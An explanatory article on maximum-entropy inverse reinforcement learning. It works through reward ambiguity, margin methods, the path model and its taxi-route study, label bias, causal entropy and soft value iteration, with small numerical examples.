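# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its deep, adversarial and multi-agent extensions

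## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is ambiguous

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns an agent a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead watches an agent act and tries to infer a reward that would explain its behaviour. The observed agent is often called the expert, but "demonstrator" is more neutral because the agent may not act well.

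Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system optimises. They also found that a great many rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has shaped the field since. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), addresses this by choosing the least committed model of the demonstrator that still matches the data. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later version of it as the most popular formulation of IRL.

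### A driver as a decision process

Ziebart and colleagues studied how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose routes, modelling the road network as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the Pittsburgh model, each state is one of over 300,000 road segments, and an action is a move onto the next segment at a junction. The trip ends at the destination state, where no more reward accrues.

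A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is one sequence of states and actions from start to end, in this case one trip. The standard measure of a policy is its expected return,

J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E_π is the average over the trajectories that π produces. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. With γ = 1 every step counts equally, which suits trips that end. An optimal policy has the highest expected return available.

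Much early work on IRL assumes a reward that is linear in features: r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). The vector φ lists measured properties of a state or action, and θ holds one weight for each. The taxi model had 22 features, among them miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the average:

J(π) = θ·μ(π), with μ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

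The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, meaning the average total of each feature along a trajectory, such as six miles of motorway per trip.

A finer description of behaviour is the occupancy measure, which records how often, discounted over time, a policy visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

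The expected return is then the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, for any reward, linear or not. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy. Feature expectations reduce several hundred thousand visit frequencies to 22 numbers, so many different ways of driving can produce the same values.

### Why infer a reward at all

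An alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a policy that maps states to actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of cloning with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at one junction, but has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the demonstrator never visited. A robot that has instead learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route anywhere those features are known.

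Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, tried this on maps. They demonstrated paths in one region, learned a reward from terrain features, and used it with a standard path planner in a separate region. The planner kept to the road in the new region when the demonstration had done so, but took different routes over the same ground after a stealthier demonstration.

A person can also interpret a reward. Ziebart and colleagues converted their learned weights into seconds, giving a time penalty for each kind of turn and each mile of each road type, plus a fixed 1.4 seconds per road segment. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drove a simulated car in several styles for two minutes each. Their method gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the style that aimed to hit as many cars as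 possible.

Some evidence suggests that learning a reward also takes fewer demonstrations than copying actions. Abbeel and Ng also tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks, only a few of which carried reward. The method approached the demonstrator's performance after a handful of trajectories, while methods that copied actions needed far more. But Abbeel and Ng had supplied the 64 blocks as features, so the true reward was certain to have the form the method assumed.

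Imitating a demonstrator does not always require a reward. Many IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement-learning problem at every step, and Ho and Ermon ask why anyone should do that much computation if the aim is only to act like the demonstrator. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, doubts that IRL makes sense in fields such as finance, where the rewards are already grounded in real things. The case for IRL is strongest where the reward is hard to write down and the environment will change.

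### Matching features matches the return

Abbeel and Ng proved that if the true reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ, an imitator can do as well as the demonstrator's policy π_D without learning the weights θ.

1. For every policy π, J(π) = θ·μ(π), because the reward is linear in the features.
2. Therefore J(π_D) − J(π) = θ·(μ(π_D) − μ(π)).
3. If μ(π) = μ(π_D), the right-hand side is zero, whatever θ is.

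An approximate match still limits the difference in returns. If θ has length at most 1 and the two vectors of feature expectations are within ε of each other, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the returns differ by at most ε.

The argument does not assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so a poor driver's imitator earns the same poor return. It relies on the reward being linear in the features, but small departures from linearity do little harm. Abbeel and Ng bound the imitator's shortfall by a constant times the largest size of the part of the true reward that the features miss. The observer must also estimate μ(π_D) from a finite number of trips, and the number that suffices grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

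Two restrictions on the guarantee are easier to overlook. It holds only in the environment where the demonstrations were given, so a policy that matches a driver's motorway mileage in Pittsburgh is not guaranteed to perform well in Cleveland. It also covers only the return. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, which would be useful for finding a policy in a new city.

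### Many behaviours, many rewards

Consider a commuter with three routes to work and a reward that depends only on two features.

| Route | Motorway miles | Local-road miles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 |

Someone who takes route B every day has feature expectations of (6, 4). So does anyone who takes A and C with equal probability p and B the rest of the time, including someone who tosses a coin each morning between A and C (p = 1/2). If the reward is −1 per motorway mile and −3 per local mile, routes A, B and C score −16, −18 and −20, and all of these commuters average −18, as the guarantee requires. But they take route C at different rates, which may matter a good deal if C passes a school and the features do not record schools.

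This is the ambiguity of behaviours: many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature expectations. To choose among them one needs a way to compare probability distributions. The entropy of a distribution p over trajectories,

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ),

measures how spread out it is. Always taking B has entropy 0, the coin toss between A and C has log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a third each has log 3 ≈ 1.10, the highest possible with three routes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

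D(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log( p(τ) / q(τ) ),

measures how badly q serves as a model of p. It is zero only when the two agree, it is infinite when q rules out something that happens under p, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. When q is uniform over n trajectories, D(p‖q) equals log n − H(p), so the distribution with the highest entropy is also the one closest to uniform. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy rule would pick a third each for this commuter.

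A separate problem is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the observer knows for certain that the commuter takes route A every day. Weights of (−1, −3) make A the best route. So do (−2, −6), which only change the scale, (0, −1), under which motorway driving carries no penalty, and (1, −1), for someone who enjoys the motorway. Route A is optimal whenever the local-road weight is at most twice the motorway weight. Even (0, 0) qualifies, because every route then scores zero and is equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy.

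Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that rescaling a reward never changes the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, a particular kind of added bonus. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, often only in states that the demonstrations never reached. For example, weights of (−1, −3) and (0, −1) both explain the commuter's old route perfectly. But in a city that offers 20 miles of motorway or 5 miles of local road, the first favours the local road, at −15 against −20, while the second favours the motorway, at 0 against −5.

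In one driving style from Abbeel and Ng's car simulation, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other traffic. The learned reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. The resulting policy imitated the demonstration well. But taken at face value, the weights mean that leaving the road is far better than changing lanes, and the two-minute demonstration contains no evidence for that ranking because the driver never left the middle lane.

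Observing behaviour for longer does not by itself resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who trace the point to Stuart Russell's work in 1998, note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that every IRL algorithm also needs a model of how behaviour arises from reward, and that the real relationship is very complex in humans. One such model assumes that the commuter always takes the best route, which is doubtful.

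### Margin methods and the imperfect driver

Because many rewards can make the observed policy optimal, early work added a further criterion for choosing among them. Ng and Russell used linear programming to find the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the largest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, under which all policies perform equally well.

Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into an iterative algorithm. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights θ, of length at most 1, that maximise the margin by which the demonstrator's expected reward exceeds that of every policy found so far. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies and repeats. When the margin falls below ε, some mixture of the listed policies matches the demonstrator's feature expectations to within ε. The imitator draws one policy from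 that mixture at the start of each trip and follows it throughout. Ziebart and colleagues object that many different mixtures may match a suboptimal demonstrator, and that the method offers no principle for choosing one.

An imperfect demonstrator also undermines the search for weights. Suppose the commuter takes route A on nine days and route C on the tenth. Under any weights that favour A, a driver who always takes A does better than this commuter, and the same is true for C. The only weights under which no driver does better are those that make all three routes equal, including (0, 0). These weights give a margin of zero and do not favour A, even though the commuter took it on nine days out of ten.

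Ratliff and colleagues softened the requirement with maximum margin planning. The demonstrated route must beat every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between them, measured for instance by how many states the alternative visits that the demonstrator did not. A slack variable allows violations but penalises them, so the learned weights can favour the motorway despite the penalty for the tenth day. Gammelli and colleagues credit this tolerance with keeping the method useful when demonstrations are noisy.

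Ziebart and colleagues see significant drawbacks in maximum margin planning when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often with imperfect drivers, and also with sensible drivers whose reasons the model leaves out, such as a child to drop at school on route C. Slack does keep the method from returning the all-zero answer. But the designer sets the penalty for a violation and the measure of difference between routes by hand, and together these determine how far one unusual trip moves the weights. The method can predict a route but can't assign it a probability, so it penalises the tenth day's trip instead of representing it as a choice this commuter makes about a tenth of the time.

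## The maximum-entropy model of paths

Ziebart and colleagues handle the unusual tenth trip by giving every route a probability. They work with a distribution P(τ) over whole paths from a start to a destination, without discounting, and they treat the road network as deterministic, so that a given turn always leads to the same road segment. (Random outcomes need a correction.)

Let φ(τ) be the total of each feature along path τ, and let μ_D be the average of those totals over the observed trips. The problem is then to maximise the entropy H(P) subject to

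Σ P(τ) φ(τ) = μ_D and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The first constraint preserves Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about returns, and the entropy settles whatever the constraints leave open.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi data, gives an extreme example of what maximum entropy avoids. A model could match a driver's monthly total of 136 interstate miles and 12 bridge crossings by putting them all into a single trip that goes in circles. The maximum-entropy distribution spreads the same mileage and crossings over many trips.

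### From entropy to exponentiated rewards

The solution comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns each constraint into a weighted term in the objective. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the steps for a slightly more general problem. For a deterministic road network they reduce to these:

1. Give each feature constraint a multiplier, collected in a vector θ, and give the constraint that probabilities sum to one a multiplier η. The function to make stationary is −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) φ(τ) − μ_D) + η(Σ P(τ) − 1).
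2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of a single path and set the result to zero: −log P(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + η = 0.
3. Solve for the probability: P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) · exp(η − 1).
4. The factor exp(η − 1) is the same for every path, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one.

The result is

P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·φ(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all paths τ′ from the start to the destination. Z is the partition function. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution does as well.

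The multipliers θ are the weights of a linear reward, although the original problem uses only features and entropy. This is because θ·φ(τ) is the sum of θ·φ(s, a) along the path, which is the path's return under that reward. Two paths with equal returns are equally probable, and a path with one more unit of return than another is e (about 2.72) times as probable.

Under the path model, the scale of the reward reflects how consistently the commuter chooses. Weights of (−1, −3) and (−2, −6) per motorway and local mile explained the commuter's daily choice of route A equally well. Now the smaller weights give routes A, B and C probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, while the larger weights give 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. The all-zero reward also no longer explains every possible behaviour, because it gives each route a probability of one third.

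The commuter who takes A on nine days and C on the tenth averages 9.2 motorway miles and 2.4 local miles per trip. The maximum-entropy distribution with those averages is 82.6% for A, 14.7% for B and 2.6% for C. The model allows for the trip on C, but because it is fitted only to the average mileage, it underestimates how often that trip happens and gives a substantial share to B, which the commuter never takes.

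### A worked example

Suppose three routes join two suburbs, only one of them uses a motorway, and drivers take that one on 70% of trips. A single feature, equal to 1 for the motorway route and 0 for the others, describes the choice. The motorway route has weight exp(θ) and each of the others has weight exp(0) = 1, so matching the data requires

exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 2) = 0.7.

This gives exp(θ) = 4.667 and θ = ln(4.667) ≈ 1.54. The local routes get 1/6.667, or 15%, each.

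The entropy of this distribution is 0.819 nats (the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural). A split of 70%, 30% and 0% matches the motorway share equally well, but its entropy is only 0.611 nats. This split assumes that people use only one of the two local routes, and the feature provides no evidence about which local route they use.

Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal reason for preferring high entropy, based on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit the data. In the example, the 70/15/15 model has an average loss of 0.819 however drivers split between the local routes. The 70/30/0 model has an average loss of 0.611 if drivers split exactly that way, but an infinite loss if even one takes the route with zero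 probability. In general, the maximum-entropy model has the same average loss under every distribution that fits the data, because log P(τ) = θ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ), and the average of this over trips depends only on the average features.

### The same weights by maximum likelihood

With one feature, a line of algebra gives θ. With 22 features and a whole city there is no such formula, and the observer has to search. The natural thing to maximise is the average log probability of the observed trips,

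L(θ) = θ·μ_D − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = μ_D − Σ P(τ) φ(τ),

or observed features minus expected features. It is zero exactly when the features match. Maximising entropy under the matching constraint and maximising the likelihood of an exponential model are therefore the same problem, and they give the same θ.

Gradient ascent raises the motorway weight when the model predicts fewer motorway miles than the demonstrators drove, and lowers it when the model predicts more. In the example, the model predicts a motorway share of 33.3% at θ = 0, against the observed 70%, a gap of 0.367. A step of that size moves θ to 0.367 and the prediction to 41.9%. The next step moves θ to 0.648 and the prediction to 48.9%, and the steps shrink as θ approaches 1.54.

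The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so the likelihood has no separate local peaks where the search could get stuck. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues count this as a main advantage over earlier probabilistic methods, whose likelihoods can have several such peaks.

However, an exact match is not always possible. If the commuter's model has a feature for the school on route C, the only distribution that fits is 90% for A, 10% for C and nothing for B. The model computes each route's probability from an exponential, which is never zero, so the search pushes the weights towards infinity without ever reaching an exact match. Rich feature sets can cause the same problem, since they can force a model to reproduce the training trips exactly. In their companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues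 subtract a penalty on the squared weights from the likelihood, which keeps the weights moderate but makes the match slightly imperfect.

### Counting visits without listing paths

The gradient requires an average over every path, and a city has too many paths to list. A grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion routes between opposite corners, even counting only those without detours. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, trace the idea of computing the average without listing the paths to a traffic model that Dial published in 1971.

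Features belong to individual road segments and turns, so the expected features of a trip are the sum of D(s, a) φ(s, a) over all states and actions, where D(s, a) is the expected number of times the trip takes action a in state s. Two sweeps over the network compute D.

The backward pass computes Z(s), the total exponentiated return of all paths from s to the destination. It sets Z = 1 at the destination and repeatedly applies

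Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The forward pass does the same from the other end. It computes Z′(s), the total for all paths from the start to s, by setting Z′ = 1 at the start and adding up the contributions of every action that leads into s. The expected use of an action is then

D(s, a) = Z′(s) exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(start).

The numerator covers every way of reaching the action, the action itself and every way of finishing the trip. The denominator covers all trips.

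In the worked example, suppose the motorway route leaves the start on its own, while the two local routes share a street up to a junction J and split there. The backward pass gives Z(J) = 1 + 1 = 2 and Z(start) = 4.667 + 2 = 6.667. The forward pass gives Z′(J) = 1. We can then compute the expected use of the motorway, 4.667/6.667 = 0.7, and of the shared street, 2/6.667 = 0.3, without listing any paths.

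The backward pass also yields a driving policy, π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s). In this example, the policy chooses the motorway with probability 0.7 at the start and each of the two roads at J with probability 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every intermediate Z and leaves exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(start), which is the path's probability under the path model. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, point out that the recursive logit model of transport research uses the same recursion, although it assumes that travellers always take the best option and that their utilities contain random terms the analyst can't see.

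Z can diverge when the road network contains loops, even if every reward is negative, because a driver may in principle circle a block any number of times and Z sums over all the resulting paths. Suppose two loops start and end at the same junction and each has a reward of −0.5. Each extra circuit multiplies a path's weight by exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, but the driver can choose either loop, so the total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per circuit and the sum diverges. Ziebart and colleagues argue that the entropy-maximising reward weights must give a finite Z if the demonstrated trips reach their destinations. For the taxi study, they also restricted training to a fixed set of reasonably good paths, which saved time and excluded most loops. Snoswell and colleagues later found, and Ziebart confirmed, that the passes printed in the 2008 paper only approximate the expected visits.

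### Label bias

Earlier probabilistic methods assigned probabilities to individual actions. In these action-based models, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally. This resembles the policy above, but Q*(s, a) depends only on the best continuation, while Z(s′) sums over all of them.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three paths of equal reward from A to B. Path 3 leaves A by itself, while paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch before they separate. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based model gives 50% to each of the two equally good actions at A, then splits one of those halves between paths 1 and 2, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. It also gives a different distribution for the return trip from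 B to A over the same roads. Because the action-based model divides probability separately at each junction, paths that run through many junctions end up with less. This effect is called label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence.

Label bias can make the worst path the most likely one. Suppose paths 1 and 2 have a return of 0 and path 3 has a return of −0.5. The action-based model assigns a probability of 37.8% to path 3 and 31.1% to each of the others. The maximum-entropy model assigns 23.3% to path 3 and 38.4% to each of the others.

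The choice between an action-based model and the path model also changes the reward that an observer infers. In the motorway example, the action-based model compares the motorway with only the best local route, so exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1) = 0.7 and θ is 0.85, instead of 1.54 under the path model. If drivers took the motorway half the time, θ would be 0 under the action-based model, meaning no preference for motorways, and ln 2, about 0.69, under the path model.

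Whether a third each is the better answer depends on how different the paths are. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of one building they pass, most people would call them the same route, and 50/25/25 seems more sensible. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested this with 80 online participants who picked a path around an obstacle on a small grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw the same left path but three similar paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The exponential path model, given the first group's preferences, predicted 23%. The paper's alternative model, which divides each path's weight by its similarity to the other paths, predicted 47.5%, which was statistically compatible with the observed 41%.

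This was a toy task, and only 37 people's answers counted in the second group. But transport researchers know the problem well from real roads. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes how standard logit models give unrealistic probabilities to overlapping routes, and how a common remedy adds a correction for overlap to each route's utility.

Fitting the weights can hide the problem until the map changes. If the two local routes in the motorway example were nearly identical and the city closed one, its drivers would presumably switch to the other, leaving the motorway share at about 70%. But the path model, with θ fixed at 1.54, predicts a rise to 4.667/5.667, or 82%.

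### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who drove for more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They matched the records to the road network and cut them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the remainder for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. All drivers shared one set of weights.

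Given the start and destination of a test trip, each method predicted the route. The action-based model appears twice below because the prediction can be either the model's most probable path or the path with the highest return under its learned weights.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance | Average log probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
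| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, highest return | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The improvements are modest, though Ziebart and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. The maximum-entropy model correctly predicts a share of the distance traveled that is about one percentage point higher than the best action-based model's, and 6.4 points higher than that of a method that assumes everyone takes the fastest route and learns nothing from the drivers. On 47% of trips, its predicted route still differs from the real one over more than a tenth of the distance.

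The difference in log probability is larger. A gap of 1.06 means that the maximum-entropy model gave the actual route nearly three times as much probability, as a geometric average over trips. One would expect removing label bias to help here, since label bias distorts probabilities more than it distorts the choice of a single best route. But part of the gap may come from the restricted set of paths, because a model that considers fewer routes can give each one more probability.

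No method that predicts a single route per trip could come close to 100%. For the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 students about seven routes between two familiar places. No more than eight students ever chose the same route, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. So some of the remaining error comes from differences among drivers, and some comes from circumstances that the 22 features leave out.

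The companion paper adds some of those circumstances, including time of day, accidents, congestion and road closures, and a separate adjustment for each road segment. The distance matched rises to 82.6%, but that model also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the gain can't be attributed to context alone. Predictions of the driver's next turn at 55,725 intersections give a cleaner comparison. The model was right 91.0% of the time without the extra context and 93.2% with it, while the best model based on turn frequencies reached 86.2%.

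Snoswell and colleagues later tested the original algorithm on taxi trips in Porto, where it did far worse than predicting the shortest route. Their exact version did better than that baseline.

### Guessing the destination

A model that gives probabilities to routes can also work backwards from a partial route to where the driver is going. Suppose a driver has travelled from A to B. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each destination by the probability of the observed stretch for someone heading there:

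P(destination | A to B) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination).

Each Z sums the exponentiated returns of all paths between its two points, and the passes already compute these sums. The return from A to B is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The ratio measures how much the drive so far has improved the driver's prospects of reaching each destination.

For example, suppose log Z from A is −10 for both an eastern and a western destination, while from B it is −11 for the eastern one and −8 for the western one. The ratios of Z from B to Z from A are then e⁻¹ and e². If the two destinations were equally likely at the start, the western one is now about 20 times as likely as the eastern one, which gives it a probability of 95%. Under the model, a driver going to the eastern destination could still head west first, but this is improbable.

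Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 trips whose destinations could be anywhere in the city. They compared it with Predestination, an earlier system that lays a grid over the map and assumes drivers move efficiently across it. With 20% of a trip observed, the path model's average guess was 5.81 km from the true destination, against 7.27 km for the best version of Predestination. With 60% observed, Predestination was slightly closer, at 4.46 km against 4.70 km, and with 90% observed the path model was closer again, at 3.32 km against 3.69 km.

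How the model's probabilities are converted into a single predicted destination matters more than the choice between the two systems. Early in a trip, many destinations are still plausible, and the most probable one may be across the city from the actual one. After 10% of the trip, predicting the most probable destination gave an error of 11.18 km, while predicting the probability-weighted average of the possible locations gave 6.70 km.

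## Random environments and causal entropy

In a road network, a left turn at a given intersection always leads to the same street. In many other settings, an action can have several results, for example because a wheel slips or a gust hits a helicopter. The path model needs a correction in these settings because it scores whole trajectories, which depend on chance as well as the agent's choices.

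Snoswell and colleagues write the 2008 model for random environments as

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ)) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

which multiplies each path's exponentiated return by the probability of the transitions along it. Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with a small example, simplified from one by Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent can take a sure route to a goal worth 1. It can also take a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 the other half. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so a sensible agent avoids it. Without discounting, the path model gives:

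| Trajectory | Transition probability × exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sure route | 1 × e¹ = 2.718 | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, ending at the goal | ½ × e¹ = 1.359 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, ending in disaster | ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

So the model predicts the shortcut on a third of trips, and practically all of those trips end well. No policy can produce this distribution, because an agent that took the shortcut a third of the time would meet disaster on a sixth of its trips. Its average return would be −15.8 per trip, whereas the average under the model's distribution is 1.

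Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probability into the exponent, where it becomes a penalty of −log P(s′ | s, a) for reaching s′. The penalty for a lucky coin toss is log 2, or 0.69 units of reward, however bad the other outcome is. Discounting can make the error worse because the shortcut arrives a step earlier. If the first step counts in full and the second is multiplied by γ, the model gives the shortcut a higher probability than the sure route whenever γ is below 1 − log 2, about 0.31.

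### Separating the agent's randomness from the environment's

The entropy of a distribution over trajectories has separate parts for the agent and the environment. For a fixed starting state and no discounting,

H(τ) = Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum is the transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the results of actions are. The second is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who has seen everything up to that moment. A policy can increase the total by choosing actions with uncertain results. If disaster were worth 1, like the goal, a policy that maximised the total would take the shortcut two-thirds of the time, only because the shortcut has two possible endings. A policy that maximised only the causal entropy would take each route half the time.

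The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states conditions each action on states that come after it. In the example, only the sure route passes through an intermediate state, so the full sequence of states always reveals which route the agent took. The conditional entropy is therefore zero for every policy, and maximising it can't select one.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this with an idea from the theory of communication channels with feedback. They factor the probability of a trajectory into the agent's part, a product of terms P(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁), and the environment's part, a product of transition probabilities. The observer takes the environment's part as given and estimates only the agent's. In the Markov case, the problem is to maximise

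H(π) = E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ] subject to μ(π) = μ_D,

where μ_D again holds the demonstrator's feature expectations. The policy may depend on the time step t when the number of steps T is finite. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee survives, since the constraint is the same as theirs.

Ziebart and colleagues describe this problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer say it generally isn't. Both are right, because they use different variables. Feature expectations contain products of action probabilities from different time steps, so they are linear in the products along whole trajectories, which Ziebart and colleagues use as variables, but not in the individual probabilities πₜ(a | s).

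### Soft value iteration

As in the path model, each feature constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, and the multipliers θ become the weights of a reward r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). For fixed θ, the policy has to maximise

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ],

which is the expected return plus the causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer solve this by differentiating with respect to every action probability at once. Working backwards from the last step is quicker:

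1. At the last step, the policy in state s must maximise Σₐ π(a | s)(r(s, a) − log π(a | s)), with probabilities that sum to one.
2. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η for the sum, gives r(s, a) − log π(a | s) − 1 + η = 0. So π(a | s) is proportional to exp(r(s, a)).
3. Let V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a)). Then π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) − V(s)), and r(s, a) − log π(a | s) equals V(s) for every action. V(s) is therefore also the value of the maximum.
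4. One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the states it may lead to. Call this Q(s, a). The problem is the same as in step 1 with Q in place of r, and so on back to the start.

The result is the soft Bellman equations and the policy that goes with them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)),

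π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Soft value iteration applies the first two equations repeatedly. Ordinary value iteration, the standard planning method for an MDP, differs only in setting V(s) to the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a "soft" maximum because it is never below the largest value and, with n actions, exceeds that value by at most log n. When T is finite, one sweep from the last step to the first solves the equations. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, repeated sweeps converge to a single solution, and the policy no longer depends on time.

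The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the soft advantage of an action. It equals the log probability of the action, so it is never positive.

For the risky shortcut, the calculation is now:

- Q(sure route) = 1.
- Q(shortcut) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5.
- V = log(e¹ + e⁻⁴⁹·⁵) ≈ 1.
- π(shortcut) = exp(−49.5 − 1) = e⁻⁵⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²².

The path model's backward pass has almost the same form, but it replaces the average of V(s′) with the logarithm of the average of exp(V(s′)). For the shortcut this is 1 − log 2, or 0.31, because the better outcome contributes most of the average of exponentials. The logarithm is never smaller than the plain average of V(s′), and the two are equal only when all outcomes have the same value. The path model is therefore systematically risk-seeking. For a given reward, it overrates every action whose outcomes differ in value.

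### The full algorithm

To fit the reward weights, the observer alternates between planning and a gradient step:

1. Compute the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_D and choose starting weights θ.
2. Run soft value iteration for r = θ·φ to get the policy π.
3. Push the starting distribution forward. If Dₜ(s) is the probability of being in s at time t, then the policy takes action a there with probability Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s), and the transition probabilities spread this over the next states to give Dₜ₊₁.
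4. Add up γᵗ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) φ(s, a) over all times, states and actions to get μ(π).
5. Change θ by a small step in the direction μ_D − μ(π), and repeat from step 2 until the gap is negligible.

The method needs to know the transition probabilities and to visit every state, which limits it to environments small enough to list.

Suppose a demonstrator takes the shortcut on a third of trips and so meets disaster on a sixth, and the observer wants to know how much worse disaster is than the goal. The only feature, with weight θ, is 1 for disaster and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, the policy takes each route half the time and meets disaster on a quarter of trips, more often than the demonstrator does, so the first step lowers θ. θ settles at −1.39, where the shortcut has a value of −0.69 and is half as likely as the sure route, which matches the demonstrator's choices.

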